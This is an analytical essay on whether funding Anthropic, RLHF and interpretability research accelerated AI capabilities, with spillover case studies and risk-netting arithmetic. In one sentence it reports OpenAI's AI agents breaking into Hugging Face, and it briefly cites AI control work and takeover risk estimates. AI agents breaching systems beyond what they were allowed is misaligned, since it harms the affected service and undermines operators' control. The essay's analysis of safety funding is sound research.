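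The investors' approval may have mattered more than their money. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn said the same worry had made him hesitate. He wasn't sure, but thought it plausible that sympathetic investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

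The investors gained little formal control. Moskovitz had an observer's seat on the board and no vote. Tallinn passed up a seat and argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a former head of MIRI, who served until 2024. It is unclear what difference Muehlhauser made. In 2023 Anthropic declined to sign an open letter from Tallinn's Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in AI development, saying it doesn't sign petitions. Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed" and that he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems, though he considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than the other labs he had seen.

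### A more careful competitor

As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude models rank with the best from OpenAI and Google, and the company has more than 5,000 employees. In its November Nasdaq listing, it sold $81.3 billion of shares, about 650 times what it raised in its first funding round. This growth is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish in 2022 not to race ahead, so the case for a positive entry depends on how Anthropic has behaved at the frontier.

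Anthropic's safety research is the best-documented benefit. By the second funding round, the company had worked out mathematically how some small language models produce their behaviour, and had released data to help other labs train models towards human preferences. Tallinn also credited it with Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, and with holding back its Claude chatbot, which it could have released much earlier, to deal with safety concerns. Some of this research would have happened at OpenAI or in universities without Anthropic, since many of the same people would have been doing it.

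Anthropic also publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023, which describes the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. That order fits what a spokesperson told Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful. But governments and outside researchers were asking all the labs for such policies in 2023, so it is plausible, but not proven, that Anthropic influenced its rivals.

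Critics say the policy has since become weaker, for instance by dropping a commitment to plan for pauses. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* accuses the company of watering down AI bills and argues that a stock market listing will inevitably weaken its governance. Anthropic has some protection from shareholder pressure. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general matters and that an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. How much a trust can do in a crisis is unknown, and OpenAI's board also had the formal power to dismiss Altman.

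Several former allies no longer think Anthropic's caution is enough. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September over safety, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. These critics know the field, but their judgements about future danger don't show whether another company in Anthropic's place would have been worse.

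The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that opinions of the company depend on how hard one thinks it is to make powerful AI safe. If competent and conscientious engineering is enough, having a careful company in the lead is very valuable. If it isn't, a careful leader may reach the same disaster as a less careful one, and the main effect of founding Anthropic was to add a strong competitor.

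### A stronger race

The most concrete evidence that Anthropic intensified the race is a 2023 report in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If the report is right, Anthropic helped start the rush of early 2023 even while it was holding Claude back. It would share responsibility for the time lost because of ChatGPT, which Christiano estimated at one to four weeks and Habryka at 8 to 16 weeks. Nobody has estimated how much later OpenAI would have released ChatGPT without the rumour, and with a delay of a month or two it would still have come out before GPT-4.

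Anthropic also drew most of its early employees from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. Those who left independent safety research to build products count as a loss to the field, because they would have continued that research if Anthropic had never raised money. But others were already at OpenAI, and many do safety research at Anthropic with better models than they could have used elsewhere.

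The capital is easier to count. The $81.3 billion from the listing is at most 27% of what the four big technology companies planned to spend in 2025, and at Christiano's rate, that would be about 81 days. This is an upper limit on the listing's effect because Anthropic won't spend the money in a single year, many buyers would otherwise have invested in other AI companies, and returns shrink as spending grows.

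The early investors' share of this depends on how much more likely they made Anthropic's existence. If they made it 1% more likely, they would be responsible for less than a day of the 81 days. If they made it 50% more likely, their share would be about 40 days. If Tallinn is right that venture capital was available, the figure is near the bottom of that range. He is not neutral, but his view is supported by the founders' record of leading the work on GPT-3 and by investors' existing interest in AI in 2021.

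### The charitable windfall

The listing also created a huge amount of money that its owners say they will give away. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes the main commitments, which at that price come to roughly:

| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | When the money can move |
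|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $70 billion | Anthropic has set no timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's match | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity | $112 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Anthropic gives up to three shares for every share an employee donates. Its board can also add another 2% of the company to the Public Benefit Fund each time Anthropic's value rises by half. The founders' pledge is the least certain of the commitments, because Anthropic describes it in a filing as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent. Estimates of the pledge's value also rose from $37.8 billion in early 2026 (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*) to about twice that in October (Sataua,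 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

None of these commitments reserves a share for AI safety. Anthropic's recent gifts include $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that helps charities use AI. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Many employees sympathise with effective altruism, so much of their money will probably go to global health and animal welfare.

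Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has made the best-known estimate of the overall increase. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports Ransohoff's figure of at least $37 billion a year in intended giving from the leading American AI companies combined. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $370 million a year; if 5% did, it would receive $1.85 billion. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, says that safety grantmakers now direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year and will soon direct more than $1 billion. Even a small share of the intended giving could therefore double the field's budget.

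### Whether the returns make up for the acceleration

An early investor can't claim credit for all this money. Most of it belongs to Anthropic, its founders and its staff, and an investor's share of the credit, like the blame for acceleration, depends on whether the investment made a difference. If venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway, the employees would have made their pledges anyway, and Tallinn and Moskovitz can count only the profit on their own shares. If their support made Anthropic 10% more likely to exist, they can claim credit for about $25 billion of the $248 billion in pledges, but they must also accept responsibility for a tenth of whatever harm Anthropic did. It is inconsistent to excuse the investment's role in the race because others would have funded Anthropic, and still credit it with the pledges.

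The returns on the investors' own shares are still large, but they belong in the safety record only after someone has spent them on safety. Moskovitz's stake is worth billions of dollars, and a spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved it to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. FTX had provided most of Anthropic's early money. Fortune (2025) reported that FTX's bankruptcy managers sold Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024 and used the proceeds to repay customers, so none of that money funded safety work.

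Money can clearly buy some useful things. Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research in November 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to analyse the breach. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that this kind of independent expertise clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

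Money is a poor substitute for lost time, though by a crude measure the trade looks excellent. If funders spend $500 million a year on AI safety, each week of their work costs about $10 million, so $1 billion would pay for about 100 weeks, far more than the 16 in Habryka's highest estimate for ChatGPT. But while a grant can pay for more researchers, it can't give a legislature back the months it needed to pass a law, and some experiments have to be run in sequence. Hazell counts only 30 to 60 people in the world who make AI safety grants, so even choosing where to send several billion extra dollars would strain the field.

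The money may also come too late. Tallinn first invested in Anthropic in 2021, and for years he couldn't sell enough of his holdings to fund everything he wanted. He admitted that his policy doesn't work too well if powerful AI arrives very soon. Some of the founders' shares may stay locked until November 2027, and Christiano thinks superintelligence might already exist by then. Even after the money is available, donors can leave it in funds with no payout deadline. A foundation that spends 10% of its remaining assets each year would take more than six years to spend half its money, assuming no investment growth.

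Donors can partly solve this by spending in advance. By early September 2026, Coefficient Giving had spent more than twice what it spent in all of 2025, and Berger has said it wants to spend faster because it expects more money to follow. Tallinn also points out that his shares pay off most when AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks his philanthropy is most needed. This is a reasonable hedge for someone who can't affect the pace of AI, but much less attractive for an investor whose money or approval helps set it.

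Counting the returns as an achievement also creates a bad incentive. Anthropic's share price rises when investors expect its models to become more capable and earn more, so the funder's credit would grow with the acceleration it is supposed to offset. A donor who had bought shares in the most reckless successful lab would look even better. A fairer record would count the acceleration in full against the donor, then credit the good done by grants paid for with profits beyond what ordinary shares could have earned. Crediting the profits as well would count the same money twice.

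### Safety funding and AI share prices

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published the day Anthropic listed, accuses effective altruists of being too friendly with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. The movement's money and people do overlap with Anthropic's. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, now works there and led the latest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, explained his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Dario Amodei denies any link to effective altruism, although eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls him a key figure in the movement's early days.

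The financial tie is about to become much stronger. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of frontier AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Canelakes cites an estimate that each dollar of Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.6 billion to charity through the Public Benefit Fund and the employee programme. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. A group that depends on this money could lose much of its budget in a crash, perhaps just as AI companies were cutting their own safety staff.

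Dependence on donors who hold Anthropic shares could also distort what safety groups say and do. A law that stopped Anthropic from training its next model would probably lower its share price and so hurt those donors, who pay for much of the field. This could happen without any corruption, because donors naturally fund people whose views they share. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects groups that evaluate models or do alignment research to receive far more money from Anthropic staff than PauseAI, which campaigns to stop frontier development, or MIRI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the foundation serves Anthropic's interests.

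That accusation is hard to test from outside, since a funder can also reject a group because it expects little from the group's work. Karnofsky has acknowledged a narrower version of the problem. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but he noted that its employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review it. METR, formerly ARC Evals, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, though many other groups have no published rule on such donations.

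Berger denies that Coefficient Giving works for Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", he told Smith, adding that it lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient Giving has also admitted that its share of AI safety funding is too large and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Donors from Anthropic would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz but would be unlikely to correct a blind spot about Anthropic.

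Moskovitz, whom Anthropic made richer, has posted several times that the company, and AI generally, is moving too fast for society to control. He gave up his personal profit by giving his shares to a nonprofit, but the nonprofit will still have less to give away if governments take his advice and slow Anthropic down.

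## Interpretability and the measurement of spillover from single papers

Anthropic's early investors also paid for interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings. If people could see how a model reaches its answers, they might catch one that was deceiving them. But someone who understands how a model works may also see how to build a better one. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* predicts for this reason that the field will speed up capabilities, although several interpretability researchers had told its author it wouldn't work that way. RLHF's disputed effects came through a product and the money that followed. Ideas from interpretability mostly spread through papers, which cite their sources, so their influence is easier to trace.

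### From induction heads to H3

In March 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a study of induction heads, circuits that let a language model copy earlier patterns. Suppose an article has mentioned Ada Lovelace, and the model has just read "Ada" again. One part of the circuit has tagged each word with the word before it. Another part finds the word tagged "Ada", which is "Lovelace", and makes the model more likely to write it next. The researchers argued that such circuits account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

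Nine months later Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this research to design a rival to the transformer. A transformer's attention layers compare each token (a word or part of one) with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. A state-space model keeps a running summary of fixed size instead:

x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

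Here u_i is the new token, x_i is the updated summary and y_i is the output. A, B, C and D are learned during training. The computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were worse at language than transformers.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two tests. In the induction test, a model reads a string of letters with a special marker in it, then sees the marker again and has to produce the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and has to answer "2". Two existing state-space designs did badly, so the researchers built a layer called H3 that could pass:

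output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, and ⊙ multiplies them element by element. The shift part stores the last few tokens. When it detects that the previous token was "a", the first multiplication passes the "2" to the diagonal part, which stores it for the rest of the text. The second multiplication outputs the "2" when "a" appears again.

Fu and colleagues then trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so a lower score is better.

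| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 nearly caught up with the transformer, which suggests that the tests had detected a real weakness. But the tests only loosely predicted performance, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both of them and better on real text. The last column matters more for spillover. With two attention layers added, Gated State Spaces came within 0.2 points of H3, compared with 3 points without them, so a designer who had never heard of induction heads could have got most of the benefit by keeping a couple of attention layers.

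Anthropic's paper contributed less to H3 than the story suggests. Its main contribution was a good reason to take an old test, associative recall, seriously. Fu and colleagues say the paper inspired their tests, and they cite its argument that these skills matter for language. But they took associative recall from a 2016 paper and the multiplications from earlier work on linear attention, an approximation of attention that takes less computation. They also wrote faster code for running state-space models, and that work had nothing to do with interpretability. *Zoology* (2023) cites research on associative recall in neural networks going back to 1969, and *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) describes induction as the direct counterpart of associative recall in natural language.

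Two months after H3, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues borrowed from interpretability research in the same way in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). They used recall and induction tests, which they credited to that research, to work out which properties of attention a substitute would need. They also cited the induction-heads paper as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do. Their design, Hyena, generalised H3 and replaced its state-space parts with long convolutions, which are learned weighted sums over earlier tokens. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation.

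### What became of H3 and Hyena

Neither design replaced the transformer in language models. Hyena's descendants had the most success in biology. Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), including the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, combined several kinds of Hyena layer with a few attention layers in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*. At 40 billion parameters, their design trained 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than an optimised transformer. It became the basis of Evo 2, a model of DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes the model as the largest fully open biological AI model at its release in February 2025. Farooq, Atito and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer models in genomics*, still list Hyena's descendants among the main alternatives to transformers for reading genomes. A funder worried about general AI has little reason to record this as a harm, though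 one worried about engineered viruses might.

Later work that built on H3 came closer to the frontier. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) reused part of the design of H3, which Dao had helped create. It changed the state-space model so that B, C and the rate at which the model updates its summary depend on the current token, which lets the model retain some information and discard the rest. *Mamba* used the induction test as one of two examples to explain why this change was necessary. Its 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size.

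Mamba layers are now common in hybrids, models that mix them or similar layers with attention. In early 2025 Ku and colleagues wrote that such hybrids had struggled to displace the transformer. By October 2026 Cooper, Ma and colleagues, in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, called hybrids the "design of choice for frontier models". NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) presents a hybrid with 120 billion parameters that produces text up to 2.2 times as fast as an open OpenAI model of similar size, though several of its other features also increase speed. The companies with the strongest models rarely publish their designs, so it is hard to tell how widely they use hybrids.

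The borrowed idea therefore had some effect, but its share of the credit looks small. Many hybrids use linear attention, which predates the induction-heads paper. Cooper and colleagues also found that in the hybrids they tested, the attention layers contributed most to associative recall, the skill that H3 was supposed to give the other layers. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on models for phones and laptops, found that adding state-space or linear-attention layers to short convolutions and a little attention didn't improve quality.

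Some invented figures show how the effect might be estimated. If hybrids made AI development as a whole 5% faster, and Anthropic's paper led researchers to them a month earlier, the paper brought powerful AI forward by about a day and a half. If hybrids made development 20% faster and the paper led researchers to them three months earlier, it brought powerful AI forward by 18 days. The lower estimate seems more realistic, because the tests already existed and the people who built H3 were already working on state-space models.

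One harmless paper is also weak evidence that the next will be harmless. Ku and colleagues remark that very few changes to the transformer have delivered consistent gains at scale. If so, most interpretability papers will have no effect on capabilities, but a rare one could have a large effect. This is the pattern of hits-based giving, except that the rare large effects are harms instead of benefits.

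### Questionnaires and correlations

Tracing one paper's influence like this takes a lot of work and several years of hindsight. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a test that researchers could apply when they publish. The test is whether the work makes differential progress, meaning that it improves safety relative to general capabilities. A method passes most clearly if it makes a model safer without improving its general capabilities. For example, a better detector of unusual inputs could warn a model's operators of trouble without making the model more capable.

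The paper includes a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for authors to fill in about their own work. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, completed one for a paper on ethics. They argued that AI has to fit the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world together. Their main answers, shortened, were:

| Question | Hou and Green's answer |
|---|---|
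| How will this reduce existential risk? | Developers will see where the values at different levels conflict. |
| Which hazards does it address directly? | It clarifies what any real solution must take into account, though someone could use it to create conflict. |
| What does it affect indirectly? | It helps other researchers fit their solutions to society. |
| What is at stake? | It could help prevent harm like the attacks on minorities in Myanmar, which social media made worse. |
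| How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | It asks developers to consider safety in society before they improve capabilities. |
| How might it hasten capabilities or catastrophe? | Only as any good model of society might, though bad actors could use it. |

The last question is the most useful, because it makes authors argue against their own work. If Anthropic's researchers had answered it in 2022, they might well have written that designers of new architectures could use induction as a test. But authors who assess their own work have an obvious reason to conclude that it is safe. Hou and Green's answers contain no measurements, and it is hard to see what they could have measured for a paper on ethics.

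The sheet also includes a question, under the heading "Competitive Pressures", about whether an approach trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic usefulness. Companies tend to drop methods that do, so a method should ideally reduce capabilities very little and not increase them, which is hard to achieve.

*Safetywashing*, the 2024 study of safety benchmarks, replaced authors' judgement with statistics. Its researchers, who included Hendrycks and Mazeika, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores in a table B, adjusted so that every test had the same average and spread. They then calculated the set of weights, PC₁, that captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can:

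capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)_i

This number accounted for about 71% of the variation. The researchers ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on each safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and 0% means no relationship.

Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capabilities. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Their correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the alignment measures were much like extra capability tests.

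These figures describe the models of 2024 and are less precise than they look. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 62% is compatible with a true value from about 30% to 80%, and many of the models came from the same few families. As the researchers acknowledged, a low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test of something irrelevant to safety could have one too.

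The bigger problem for judging a grant is that the study compares different models, while spillover is about what one technique does to a model. A safety benchmark can correlate closely with capability even if a particular technique improves only safety. To measure the technique's effect, a researcher would have to train the same model with and without it and compare both safety and capability scores. Even that test would have missed the spillover from the induction-heads paper, which described existing models and didn't improve any. What little spillover it had appeared in other people's models months later.

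### What the scores miss

RLHF is a harder case for these methods because researchers did compare models with and without it, and its measured effect on capabilities depends on which tests count. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up less information than GPT-3 and did slightly worse on some public tests of language ability. That looks close to ideal by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard. But customers strongly preferred InstructGPT, so if Chatbot Arena had existed and counted as a test of capability, RLHF would have seemed to increase capabilities a great deal.

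The main charge against RLHF is that it helped make ChatGPT a success and so drew in money and competitors. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* argues that the everyday safety benefits of such work would have to outweigh that increase in interest and investment. No choice of tests would settle the charge, because Christiano and Habryka had to argue about investment totals, release dates and what rival companies would have done, none of which a model's scores measure.

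Scores are therefore best suited to research like interpretability, where any harm would come from someone building a more capable or efficient model. They can also help a funder reject capabilities work labeled as alignment. But a funder who used only these scores would record almost no harm from RLHF.

### Spillover and opportunity cost

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a different complaint in 2026, that interpretability had hurt AI safety by absorbing people. This is a complaint about opportunity cost, since those people could have worked on something more useful. It could be true even if nobody had ever used an interpretability result to build a better model.

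Only part of such a loss belongs in a funding record as harm. Suppose a foundation pays 20 people to study interpretability. Fifteen of them would otherwise have worked outside AI safety, and five left safety jobs that other donors were already paying for. If the five were doing more valuable work before, the difference is a harm, because they would have continued that work without the foundation's money. The foundation might also have done better by paying the other fifteen to study something else, but that is a missed opportunity, which the record should not count as harm.

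No one knows how many researchers were like the five. Interpretability offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, and it resembles ordinary science, so it probably attracted some people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. Shlegeris also has a stake in the question. Redwood mainly studies AI control (ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned) and competes with interpretability groups for recruits and grants.

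He has some support from within the field. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. It now tries to solve problems that bear directly on making AGI go well, checks its progress on measurable tasks, and wants more researchers to do the same. The change suggests that some of the team's earlier effort could have been put to better use, though the team didn't say that the work had been harmful.

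But practical work may bring more spillover. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* observes that the best interpretability techniques tend to be able to improve models directly. The field's spillover may have been small so far partly because its results were hard to use for anything, including safety. If interpretability researchers follow DeepMind's advice and succeed, the opportunity cost that worries Shlegeris should fall, and AI companies will have more reason to use the researchers' findings.

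## Netting accelerated capabilities against safety gains

Research that makes AI safer and also brings powerful AI closer can still be worth funding, provided it removes more risk than the lost time adds. The comparison fits on one line:

net change in risk = w × r − s

The net change in risk is w × r − s, where w is the number of weeks by which the work brought powerful AI forward, r is the risk that each lost week adds, and s is the risk that the safety gain removes. Risk means the probability of a catastrophe such as human extinction, in percentage points. A positive result means the work increased the risk overall.

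Both the safety gains and the capabilities advanced should be measured against what would have happened without the funding. If another lab would have developed the same technique two years later, the funded work gets credit only for two years of earlier use, and blame only for the acceleration those two years caused. A funder who treats RLHF as inevitable when counting the capabilities it advanced, but as a breakthrough when counting its safety gains, will overstate the net benefit.

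People have estimated w. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, w is half a week to two weeks on Christiano's figures and four to eight weeks on Habryka's. The safety gain is much harder to estimate. Researchers can measure how often a model makes things up, but nobody knows how to convert that into a probability of extinction. The value of r depends on what people would have done with the extra time, and hardly anyone has published an estimate of it.

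### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each lost week adds 0.01 percentage points of risk. Half a week, the lowest figure from Christiano's estimate, then adds 0.005 points, and Habryka's four to eight weeks add 0.04 to 0.08. To break even, RLHF's safety gain would have to be 8 to 16 times larger on Habryka's estimate than on Christiano's lowest figure. That ratio is the same whatever risk each week adds.

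Under elifland's conversion of extinction risk into lives, 0.01 percentage points of risk is equivalent to 800,000 deaths, four times the number of lives at the top of Alexander's list.

Two published judgements give a rough idea of how far the true rate might be from 0.01. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* guessed that each doubling of the time between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence could be worth 0.5% to 1% of the future's value. If this period lasts four years, losing one week of it reduces the future's value by about 0.0035 to 0.007 percentage points. If it lasts one year, losing a week reduces the value by about four times as much.

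*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if the world cooperates and spends ten years on safety, and at 75% if hardly anyone tries. Spread over 520 weeks, the difference is 0.13 percentage points a week. This probably overstates the effect of time alone, because the safer world also has far more political will.

| Assumed risk added per week | Gain needed for half a week | For 4 weeks | For 8 weeks |
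|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0035–0.007 points (doubling rule, four-year period) | 0.002–0.004 | 0.014–0.028 | 0.028–0.056 |
| 0.01 points (illustrative) | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.13 points (crude figure from Greenblatt) | 0.07 | 0.52 | 1.04 |

Christiano and Habryka argued at length about how much ChatGPT shortened AI timelines, but the value of the lost time is even less certain. The rates for valuing it differ by a factor of up to 37, compared with a 16-fold disagreement about the number of weeks lost.

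Under the formula, work that causes some acceleration still reduces risk when s divided by w is greater than r. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* recommends using this ratio instead of sorting research into alignment and capabilities, and criticises RLHF for providing too little safety for the acceleration it caused. But the ratio doesn't measure the size of the net benefit. A minor paper that removes 0.001 points of risk and causes a hundredth of a week of acceleration has twice the ratio of a technique that removes 0.2 points and causes four weeks. At the illustrative rate, the minor paper reduces net risk by 0.0009 points and the technique by 0.16.

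### The 0.001% trade

Participants in the 2023 forum discussion of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI tried to weigh accelerated capabilities against safety gains without a formula. A critic suggested that the grant could be strongly net negative if it had contributed even 0.001% to speeding up the AI race. Another participant replied that it seemed an amazingly good deal if the race went 0.001% faster but OpenAI became 5% more focused on alignment.

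In another reply, a critic said the answer was very sensitive to the numbers and that the real speed-up was probably far more than 0.001%. The critic liked the argument but guessed that the harm from a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the benefit of the extra focus, and said a decent counterargument might reverse this view.

If powerful AI was ten years away, a 0.001% speed-up would bring it about 53 minutes closer and, at the illustrative rate, add 0.00005 percentage points of risk. A 0.1% speed-up would bring it more than three and a half days closer and add about 0.005 points. Suppose that doubling OpenAI's attention to alignment would remove one percentage point of risk, and that the benefit is proportional. A 5% increase in attention would then remove 0.05 points, easily enough to justify either speed-up.

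The grant looks worse if it also brought staff to OpenAI. If it was responsible for a tenth of the speed-up that Greenblatt attributed to safety-minded employees, it accelerated progress by about 2.6 to 15.6 weeks, a loss of 0.026 to 0.156 points. The same gain of 0.05 points would outweigh the low estimate of that loss but fall well short of the high one.

The weakest step is converting "focus" into reduced risk. A company can pay more attention to alignment without becoming safer, and OpenAI closed its Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. The critic conceded that the trade depended on how much such attention achieves inside an organisation built to advance capabilities. Nobody in the discussion objected to netting in principle, but they disagreed about the inputs. The example sounded persuasive mainly because its author had chosen a very small input.

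### Overhang

Christiano thought delaying AI by a week was worth much less than critics of RLHF assumed. He argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. The unused potential that builds up during the slower period is called an overhang.

He made the same argument about spending. Companies that put off building larger models would start from a lower level of spending and scale up faster later. He preferred a world where training a transformative system costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, presumably because a company already spending $10 billion has less room for a sudden tenfold increase. He also expected the great majority of useful safety work to come late, when researchers could study systems that actually cheated or deceived people.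 He thought these effects together cancelled most of the benefit of slowing down.

The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that progress catches up after a delay, which would make the delay partly temporary and w smaller than it looks. The second is that most useful safety work comes late, which would make r low for an early week even if progress never catches up.

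A 2026 dispute about a much larger slowdown shows how serious catch-up could be. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has proposed Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents as a road map, not a forecast. The two countries would pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 but keep building computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that this combination would make any later breakdown of the deal far more dangerous.

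Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day by 2040. Forethought is still sympathetic to the plan, but leans towards pausing the growth of computing power first and letting software advance slowly.

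The main reply is that a pause also slows what would fuel the catch-up. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that companies facing a pause would buy fewer chips, fund less research and attract fewer people. Some of the missing work has to happen in sequence, so extra money after the pause couldn't finish it all at once. It also argues that the direct effect of a delay should count for more than its side effects until someone shows otherwise. Even if most alignment progress comes in the last couple of years before superintelligence, a pause would shorten that period only if the industry caught up within months.

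One commenter thought this badly underestimated the danger. During a three-year pause, three new generations of chips might provide 64 times as much computation for the same money. Better algorithms could multiply that by another 64, and companies' willingness to spend could grow eightfold. The next large training run would then be effectively about 32,000 times bigger. The essay's author answered that this assumes chip makers would keep investing as before even though their largest customers had stopped buying. The commenter replied that demand for chips to run existing models and video games would continue.

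History gives the overhang argument little support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years without quite reaching the old trend. The paper suggests that bans rarely end completely, and that investors and talented people lose interest while a ban lasts.

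AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly and the technology can largely catch up. A sudden end is more plausible for a withheld alignment technique than for a legal ban, because the next inventor of RLHF could have applied it to the best available model. Full catch-up is less plausible. The models would have kept improving, but without the excitement over ChatGPT, companies would have ordered fewer data centres, and they couldn't have built the missing ones quickly. If the industry would have made up half the delay, Habryka's four to eight weeks become two to four, and the gain needed to break even at the illustrative rate falls to between 0.02 and 0.04 points.

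### A week in 2018 and a week in 2026

Christiano's claim about late safety work is stronger than his claim about catch-up, but it doesn't mean that skipping an early week of AI progress always does little harm. Suppose 100 people worked on AI safety in 2018 and 2,000 do so in 2026 (both figures are invented), and a discovery in 2018 skips a week of progress. If the safety field grows in response to what AI can do, its later growth also comes a week sooner, so the world loses only 100 researcher-weeks.

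If the field instead grows with time, because people take years to train and legislatures take years to act, the same discovery removes the last week before powerful AI arrives. All 2,000 people would have been working that week, so the loss is 20 times larger.

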